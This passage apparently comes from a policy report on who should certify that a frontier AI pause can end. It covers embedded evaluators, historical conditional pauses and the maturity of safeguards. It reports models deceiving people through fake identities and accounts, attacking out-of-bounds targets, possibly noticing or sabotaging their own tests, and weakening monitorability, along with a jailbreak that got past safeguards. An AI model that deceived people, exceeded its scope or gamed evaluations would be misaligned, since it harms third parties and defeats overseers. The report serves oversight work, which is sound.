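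Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm that helped design a company's controls could then audit them. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about these omissions.

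### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic had already promised more than the accord calls for. In September Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, had started. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

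METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the evaluators.

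The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

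Access still made a difference. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Two capable assessors had much the same data and could not agree on whether a model had passed a written threshold. Better access would not have settled the disagreement, because the threshold itself was not defined sharply enough.

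### Comparing the candidates

Seven kinds of organisation could plausibly certify that developers had met an exit criterion.

| Certifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Very high | None | Can halt only itself |
| A paid auditor | Set by contract | Strong on procedures, uneven on models | Weak if the client chooses and pays | None |
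| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | High, but very few people | Moderate; the company can end the access | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | High | Free of company money, but part of one government | Cannot block a release |
| US testing centre (CAISI) | Mostly by agreement | Good, with limited staff | Free of company money, but exposed to politics | Cannot block a release |
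| A licensing agency | Could demand it by law | Would have to recruit | Depends on how it is funded and led | Could refuse a licence |
| An international body | Whatever its members allow | Would have to borrow experts | Not tied to one country | Depends on the treaty |

Of the candidates to certify AI readiness, those with the best access have the least power. A developer should produce evidence, since nobody else can run most of the tests. But OpenAI's restart in October shows that outsiders learn little when the developer also certifies the result.

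Accenture will bring more people to evaluation than METR can. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a long pause would hurt it. According to the announcement, there are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

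The British institute is probably the most experienced government tester, but its tests can still be dangerous. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during one of the institute's security evaluations in which AI agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. A certifier needs test sites at least as secure as the developer's. Britain also has no authority over an American company's decision to resume training in Texas.

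CAISI is closer to the companies but would have only an advisory role under the proposed federal framework. The US government has stronger tools, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026, but a different office administers them and can use them without a test result.

Only a licensing agency would combine access with the power to refuse certification, as the FAA does for aircraft. It would take years to build and could misuse its power. Lifland and colleagues warn that their proposed cap on risk, which third-party assessors would enforce, is less robust to government malice or incompetence than their simpler options. A minister could pressure an agency to fail a company that had criticised the government, or to pass one that had donated to it. Exact criteria reduce this danger because they make a false verdict easier to expose.

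For a pause within the United States, the most workable arrangement would probably be for developers to run the tests, embedded evaluators to watch them and repeat a sample, and a public agency to certify the result. An elected government would then decide whether to lift the pause. To lift it without certification, the government would need something like the old Milestone B waiver.

### Capture and self-regulation

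The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills, working beside those employees for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for one of those jobs. If they earned as much as the employees, the money would come from people invested in the company. Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

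Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

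METR's record is better than this suggests. In May METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticised the small sample and loose questions in a staff survey the company had relied on. A reviewer captured by the company would be unlikely to publish such criticism. However, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, although METR approved the final text. A certifier should not let the developer edit its summary.

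The banking comparison also supports Karpf less fully than he thinks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They had ample legal power, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had been too slow to use it. A certifier seems to need legal power, but a timid one won't use it. It would help if the pause stayed in place until the certifier signed off, just as the moratorium in S. 4214 would stay in place until Congress acted.

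Karpf's larger complaint is that the heads of AI companies are setting the terms of their own regulation. He grants that Amodei is probably sincere, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and proposing rules that match what it already does. The company can revise all of this if it gets in the way. Amodei contends that good practice spreads by competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take an interest. The accord's provision for outside auditors, which came about two weeks after his September essay, is some evidence for this. But competition spreads a practice only while companies give up little by adopting it, and a company that waits for a certifier's signature could lose its lead.

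### Scarce experts, secrets and rival governments

Two and a half people cannot certify a frontier developer, and most of those who could join them already work for one. The FAA's office at Boeing had the same problem on a larger scale. But a certifier doesn't need to match the developer's staff if the exit criterion consists of definite tests. Checking that an outside team spent 30 days attacking a model without success takes far fewer people than judging the model's overall safety. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told reporters that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

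Companies also have good reason to worry about leaks, because every certifier with deep access is another target for attackers. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a certifier's decision, as the MAX case showed. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for the technical documents behind the FAA's decision to end the grounding, so that its own experts could check them. The FAA withheld much of the material as Boeing's confidential information, and a federal appeals court upheld this in 2023. For AI, a law could lessen the problem by requiring the certifier to publish the criterion and the result of each test, and to mark any redactions.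 It could also require a second certifier with the same clearance to repeat part of the confidential work.

Governments that distrust each other will not accept each other's certificates. Although Europe and the United States are allies with decades of shared aviation rules, Europe still insisted on reviewing the MAX for itself. China and the United States would trust each other much less over AI. They could set up a joint body, such as the new organisation Finke proposes, or each could appoint a certifier to examine the same evidence, with restrictions loosened only when both certifiers had signed. Requiring two signatures guards against a false certificate, but it lets either government prolong the pause by refusing. A partial remedy is to require any certifier that refuses to name the test that failed and the result that would pass.

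### Pay, appointment, appeals and liability

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually good evidence on how to appoint and pay auditors. Factories in the state had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors reported only 7% of factories in breach of the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and re-measured a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was in breach, and the factories cut their pollution.

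Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the same design that failed in Gujarat. METR relies on donations and refuses money from AI companies and from donors acting for their employees, though it discloses that companies give it a large amount of free computing. But donations are unlikely to cover certification for a whole industry. The government could fund it by charging developers a levy in proportion to their computing power, without letting any company choose its examiner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, through fees they cannot negotiate individually.

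Random assignment would be harder with AI, since there may be only three or four qualified teams. But an agency could appoint them for fixed terms, rotate them between developers and bar them for, say, two years from joining a company they had examined. Countries can reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Iran did with several in 2023, and they would probably demand the same right over inspectors from an international AI body.

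The accord has no appeals process, and an exit criterion would need one. The panel hearing an appeal should not include anyone who made the original assessment, and it should rule on the same evidence unless the developer has run new tests. The pause has to stay in force during an appeal, or a developer could end it just by filing one. Outsiders should also be able to challenge a certificate, but appeals would need a strict deadline, perhaps 60 days, so that opponents couldn't use them to extend the pause indefinitely.

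Boeing paid after the MAX crashes, but the FAA, which had certified the plane, did not. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the only pilot to stand trial. American law largely protects the government when it certifies something by mistake. In a 1984 case about a fatal fire on a Boeing 707, the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could sue over the FAA's choice of how closely to check a manufacturer's work.

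Private certifiers have less protection. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that the German firm TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in certifying a French company that made faulty breast implants. The threat of liability encourages care, but damages from a single AI catastrophe could exceed any auditor's assets, and a non-profit like METR might refuse to certify anything. A law could cap certifiers' liability for honest mistakes, require insurance up to the cap, and remove the cap for anyone who hid a failed test. The developer should remain liable whether or not the cap applies. Anthropic accepts in its Accenture announcement that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", and a certificate that ended this responsibility would give every developer a reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

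## What happened when conditional pauses came up for lifting

Governments and public agencies have written exit conditions for other pauses, and someone eventually had to decide whether to apply them. Five such decisions, about nuclear power, spaceflight, virus research, gas drilling and AI, had very different outcomes.

### California's nuclear law

A law that California passed in 1976 bars anyone from building a new nuclear power station in the state until its energy commission finds that a demonstrated method exists for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The governor appoints the commission's five members. The commission must report its finding to the state legislature, which can overturn it. The law exempted plants already running or under construction.

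No other pause has come closer to having a technology readiness threshold written into statute. Someone must have demonstrated the disposal method, but a finished repository does not have to exist, so the requirement falls around technology readiness level 6 or 7. Commissioners could disagree about how large a trial counts as a demonstration, but hardly about whether a federal agency has given its approval.

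The commission held hearings and concluded in January 1978 that no method met the condition. San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its plans for the Sundesert nuclear plant the same year.

Two other utilities took the state to court, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In April 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the waste condition without a dissent. The justices agreed that a state could not ban reactors on safety grounds, but they accepted California's explanation that it was protecting electricity customers, who would pay if utilities ran out of room for spent fuel and had to shut reactors down. They declined to investigate whether safety had been the legislators' real motive.

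The federal government has never produced the approved method. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it was reasonably confident that a repository would be available by 2007–09, and in 1990 it moved the date to 2025. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. The Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008, and the Obama administration abandoned the project two years later. If California's law had accepted an official forecast as evidence, the pause could have ended in 1984, even though the repository still doesn't exist.

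Opponents of the law have therefore tried to change it. Assembly member Devon Mathis proposed an exemption for small modular reactors in 2023, and Joaquin Arambula proposed another in 2025, but neither bill became law. Two other states dropped similar waste conditions, though they had no more evidence about permanent disposal than California did. Wisconsin repealed its condition in 2016. Kentucky replaced its own in 2017 with a requirement for a plan to store the waste, which a utility can satisfy without waiting for the federal government.

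### The Space Shuttle after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA grounded its three remaining shuttles. In August the accident investigation board made 29 recommendations and marked 15 for completion before the next flight.

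Some of the 15 recommendations were easy to check. NASA had to have at least two employees present whenever workers sprayed certain foam by hand, and enough cameras to give at least three useful views of the shuttle as it climbed. The recommendation to "initiate an aggressive program" to eliminate all debris from the tank's insulation was much harder to apply. NASA could arguably have initiated a programme within a week, but it might never have eliminated all the debris.

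NASA set up an outside task group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether it had met the intent of each recommendation. The group had no power over the launch. In June 2005 it concluded that NASA had met 12 of the 15. NASA had not eliminated dangerous debris from the tank, had not toughened the shuttle's heat shield enough, and did not have a proven way to repair damage in orbit. The group added that these gaps did not necessarily make the shuttle unsafe to fly. Seven of its members later published their own, much harsher comments, complaining that NASA's managers had kept some of the habits the accident board had criticised.

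Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to go ahead, and Discovery took off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes into the flight, a piece of foam weighing roughly 0.9 pounds came off the tank. It missed the shuttle, and by then the air was too thin to have thrown it back very hard, but NASA suspended further flights the next day. The foam came from a long ramp that engineers had considered removing but decided to leave in place.

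The task group had been right about the requirement that mattered most. But the requirements NASA had met proved useful. Columbia's managers had never obtained pictures of the damaged wing. This time, new cameras recorded the foam coming off and the crew inspected the heat shield with a new sensor boom, so managers knew within days that Discovery could return safely.

NASA removed the foam ramps and planned the next launch for July 2006. This time its chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go", because foam elsewhere on the tank might still come loose. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that a crew with a damaged shuttle could wait on the International Space Station for rescue, and the two officials accepted that the risk was mainly to the vehicle. The shuttles flew 22 missions after Columbia, the last in 2011, and no astronauts died on any of them.

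That record makes it hard to argue that NASA should have waited until it had met all 15 recommendations in full, especially as nobody ever found a way to stop the tank from shedding foam altogether. But the record doesn't prove that Griffin was right in 2005, since a decision that carried, say, a 1% risk of disaster would usually turn out well.

### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people most alters a virus in ways that may make it deadlier or more contagious. In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who were already funded to pause their work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them.

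The pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had led the government to adopt a new policy. Two assessors could agree on whether this condition had been met, since a policy either exists or doesn't, but the government could have met it without making any laboratory safer.

The deliberation was serious. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits. The National Academies held two public meetings, and a federal advisory board concluded in May 2016 that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. None of them had to certify that the risk had fallen below a set level, because the pause did not specify one. The government set the condition for lifting the pause and also decided when it had met that condition.

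In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process for the riskiest proposals, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. A panel of officials would decide for each proposal, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Supporters could reasonably say that case-by-case review suited the subject, because one experiment on a flu virus can be far more dangerous than another and a single threshold might fit neither.

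The weakness was in how officials chose which proposals to send to the panel, which had reviewed only three by 2021. GAO found in 2023 that the department had never explained what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous virus, so these officials could interpret the phrase differently. The reviews were also confidential. The public learned that the panel had approved two bird flu projects only when the magazine Science reported it in 2019, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a prominent critic of the research, objected that nobody outside could see the reasoning.

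The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The new pause was to last at least until they replaced it, nearly the same exit condition as in 2014. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. NIH had meanwhile suspended dozens of projects, including some tuberculosis projects that their scientists said posed no unusual danger.

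### Fracking in England

Fracking means pumping fluid underground to crack rock and release gas, and it can set off small earthquakes. In August 2019 a tremor of magnitude 2.9 shook houses near Blackpool, where the company Cuadrilla was drilling. Under the rules at the time, Cuadrilla had to stop work after any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. In November the government said it would issue no more permits in England until "compelling new evidence" showed that drillers could predict and manage the tremors.

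Ministers didn't say what evidence would be compelling. They could have asked for a method that forecast the largest tremor at a site to within half a magnitude. They didn't name a certifier either, so the decision stayed with whoever was business secretary. The Conservative Party also promised in its manifesto for that winter's election not to support fracking unless the science showed "categorically" that it was safe.

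After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared, the government asked the British Geological Survey in April 2022 whether scientific understanding of fracking tremors had improved. The Survey reported little progress. Forecasting the tremors remained a scientific challenge, and there were few new data from Britain, partly because the moratorium had prevented fracking there. The government published the review on 22 September and lifted the moratorium the same day.

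Jacob Rees-Mogg, the business secretary in Liz Truss's new government, did not really claim that the condition had been met. He argued that the country needed the gas and should tolerate more risk and disturbance to get it. He also pointed out that companies had fracked only three test wells in Britain and would have to drill more to get better data. This was a fair criticism of the moratorium, which, like a deployment pause that requires TRL 9, blocked the activity needed to meet its own condition. Allowing a few heavily monitored test wells might have solved this problem, but Rees-Mogg lifted the whole moratorium.

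Many Conservative MPs had promised their constituents the opposite. On 19 October the government defeated a Labour motion on fracking, but only after a chaotic evening in which MPs accused party managers of manhandling colleagues. Truss resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, told Parliament on 26 October that he stood by the manifesto, and the government restored the moratorium with its old condition. No company received a permit to frack in the 34 days that the moratorium was lifted. In 2025 the Labour government said it would ban fracking permanently, which would remove the condition for lifting the moratorium.

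### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had the company's strongest safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

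The letter set no condition for lifting the restrictions. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence "until further notice" and reports that Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company, confidentially and at once. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia but didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful whether letting a foreigner type questions into a model counts as exporting it, and a legal technology company sued over this on 23 June.

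Officials and Anthropic agreed that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find. If Sacks was right, the government had an exit condition of sorts, that Anthropic fix the jailbreak. But no official had put that condition in the letter, and Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless".

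Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), but did not name the safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter left Fable 5 restricted, so Mythos 5, the model with weaker safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense if officials were judging the users more than the model. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations approved by the government, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

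In the meantime, Anthropic had added a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless programming requests. An outside team could repeat that test and would probably get a similar figure. But the test covers only one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks. The company also tested eight other models, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration attack as Fable 5. If that is correct, the classifier did little for the world's security, because an attacker could have used one of the other models.

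It is less clear who checked the work. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's "own independent assessments". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the government's testing centre, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order and didn't have to. CAISI's verdict reached the public through Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because the finding came out in the developer's own announcement, without the test results, outsiders have very little to check. It is also hard to see what the ban was for if the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too.

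The letter of 30 June contained promises instead of a test result. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and "work diligently" with officials on standards for future releases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Two honest officials could easily disagree about whether a company was working diligently. This matters because the ban can return. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a blog post by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes the letter's final paragraph, in which the department reserves the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments.

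Anthropic thinks part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is, which left governments with "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It has joined Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others in proposing to score each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first, since weaker models could do the same. But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so a government would want somebody else to do the scoring.

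The episode changed how other companies behaved. OpenAI began a restricted release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that officials approved a general launch on 8 July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the scheme. The Center for American Progress argues that such a scheme is voluntary "in name only". It is a left-leaning advocacy group that regularly opposes President Trump, but this argument doesn't depend on its politics.

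Officials finished the detailed framework for the scheme in August and have kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the public did not know which models it covered or who had been given a copy. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two are one person's view, but news organisations confirm the secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported it in September, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement between the two sides. If the framework specifies how a restriction on a model should end, the companies may know the terms, but outsiders can't hold anyone to them.

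The testers' independence has also become less certain. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Amodei had suggested that the center could decide when a pause is warranted.

### Which criteria held

| Pause | Exit condition | Who judged it | Met when the pause was lifted? | What followed |
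|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reactors in California, from 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of waste | State energy commission, with a veto for the legislature | Never lifted | Repeated attempts to change the law |
| Space Shuttle, 2003–05 | 15 recommendations | Outside group advised; NASA decided | 12 of 15 | Foam came off again; a second grounding |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A new policy | The government that wrote the policy | Yes | Few reviews; a new pause in 2025 |
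| Fracking in England, from 2019 | "Compelling new evidence" | Ministers, with scientific advice | No | Restored after 34 days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None published | Commerce secretary, with CAISI's tests | Nobody outside can tell | An unpublished framework for later models |

Five cases can suggest why an exit criterion might hold, but they can't show how often criteria hold. The five are also unrepresentative, because people remember pauses that dragged on or ended in dispute. Including the 737 MAX grounding, which regulators lifted after checking a definite list of changes, would make the record look better.

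Two of the criteria have held, in that nobody lifted the pause without meeting them. The gain-of-function condition was easy to meet, since the government only had to adopt a policy it wrote itself. California's is much more demanding and has held since 1976. The energy commission's finding is binding, whereas the Stafford-Covey group and the British Geological Survey could only advise. The criterion is also in a statute, so a governor can't drop it alone, and the pause continues if nobody acts. By contrast, a British minister could end the fracking moratorium with a written statement, and Lutnick could end his ban with a letter.

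These protections probably deserve less credit than they seem to. No American utility ordered a new reactor for about 30 years after 1978, so utilities had little to gain financially from breaking California's rule. By contrast, NASA had a half-built space station waiting for parts, Truss faced an energy crisis, and Anthropic was losing sales on its two best models every day. Wisconsin and Kentucky also had statutes, but their legislators changed them when nuclear power came back into favour. A pause on frontier AI would face heavier commercial pressure than any of these from its first week.

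Publishing the certifier's finding seems to help even when the finding isn't binding. The task group had reported publicly that NASA was flying without meeting three recommendations, so when foam fell in July, people could immediately connect it to one of them. Because the government published the Survey's review, Rees-Mogg had to defend his decision on grounds other than science, and MPs could hold him to their manifesto. Critics of gain-of-function reviews and of the Fable 5 decision could complain about the secrecy, but they couldn't point to a test that a virus laboratory or a model had failed.

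A condition's wording made a difference mainly where it was narrow. Nobody argued for long over whether NASA had installed its cameras. Requirements for "compelling" evidence and "appropriate" safeguards left ministers free to reach whatever conclusion they needed. Rees-Mogg mostly didn't use that freedom, and admitted that he was accepting more risk.

A criterion can also last for the wrong reason. California's has lasted partly because it depends on a federal decision that utilities have no power to bring about. Even a utility with a very safe reactor design would have to wait for Congress to agree on where to bury the waste. Nevada's politicians have fought the Yucca Mountain site for decades, which has in effect given them a veto over new nuclear plants in California.

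## How measurable exit criteria for AI could be written

California's criterion has lasted, but no utility can meet it on its own. An exit criterion for AI should be just as definite but require things that developers and governments can complete. Its drafters have to choose what must be mature, describe the tests, set the passing result, and say how the results combine. They also need a way to get evidence that is available only from real use.

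### Choosing what has to be mature

The drafters could require maturity of the model, its safeguards, the developer's process for making and updating models, or the outside institutions that check them. Requiring maturity of the model itself would reward the capabilities that cause concern. Those capabilities are more useful for deciding how strong the safeguards must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses them in roughly this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes the code's requirement that companies define "measurable" tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

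An exit criterion should focus mainly on safeguards, because testers can attack them and record what happens. It can also cover the developer's process by listing the changes that require new tests.

Outside institutions also have to be ready, or nobody can run the tests properly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and soaring computing costs were straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. But if the pause can't end until a testing agency is fully staffed, a government could prolong it by underfunding the agency. A levy on developers would prevent this if it started the day the pause began.

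### A critical technologies list for AI

A list of critical safeguards would need to include at least misuse safeguards, tests for harmful goals, monitoring, protection of model weights, and incident response. As of December 2026, none of these is clearly mature enough for the most capable models.

Misuse safeguards, which stop people from getting dangerous help, are probably the most mature because companies use them every day, but their quality varies enormously. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, and for only $24 in Grok's weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a method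 that works on nearly any request) below an estimated $14,000.

That is a real achievement, but many criminal gangs can afford $14,000. An attacker who needs only one model will pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so strong protection at one company does little good if its competitors' similar models are easy to misuse. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for the whole industry, based on defences that some developers have already adopted.

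Tests for harmful goals are much less mature. They are meant to show whether a model will do harmful things nobody asked for, such as attacking a stranger's computer to finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its release, using simulated cyber evaluations with the model's filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

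Testers can find bad behaviour, but finding none is harder to interpret. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. If two of the most experienced testers can't settle that, a clean result is fairly weak evidence of safety. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems for evaluating those same models. A model with harmful goals could sabotage its own test that way.

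Monitoring may be getting worse. Companies typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading laboratories, recommended this method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examined the same trend in audits before release and investigations after an incident, drawing on 25 expert interviews. A monitor that passes its test on one model could therefore fail on the next, even if the monitor is unchanged.

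The evidence on the protection of model weights consists mostly of promises. Eleven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements* commit the company to securing its weights, but a commitment doesn't show that the security would stop a thief. Anthropic gave weight security as one reason for delaying its next training run, which suggests that it wasn't satisfied with its own. Frontier models have also become skilled at cyberattacks, so weights that were hard to steal in 2025 may no longer be.

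In response to the August incident with the fake accounts, AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work. These changes made a better exit criterion than OpenAI's promise of "additional safeguards", because an outsider could check whether the monitoring existed. The promise to reassess the design was weaker, since almost any review would satisfy it, and AISI itself judged whether it had met its criteria.

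The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps people share news of an accident, but someone still has to be able to stop the model.

### Turning "relevant environment" into test conditions

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, show how hard it is to build a realistic test and how quickly one goes out of date. *The Last Ones* imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. According to The Decoder, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in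 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the other range AISI had at the time.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models, with their safeguards off, had beaten the network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time.

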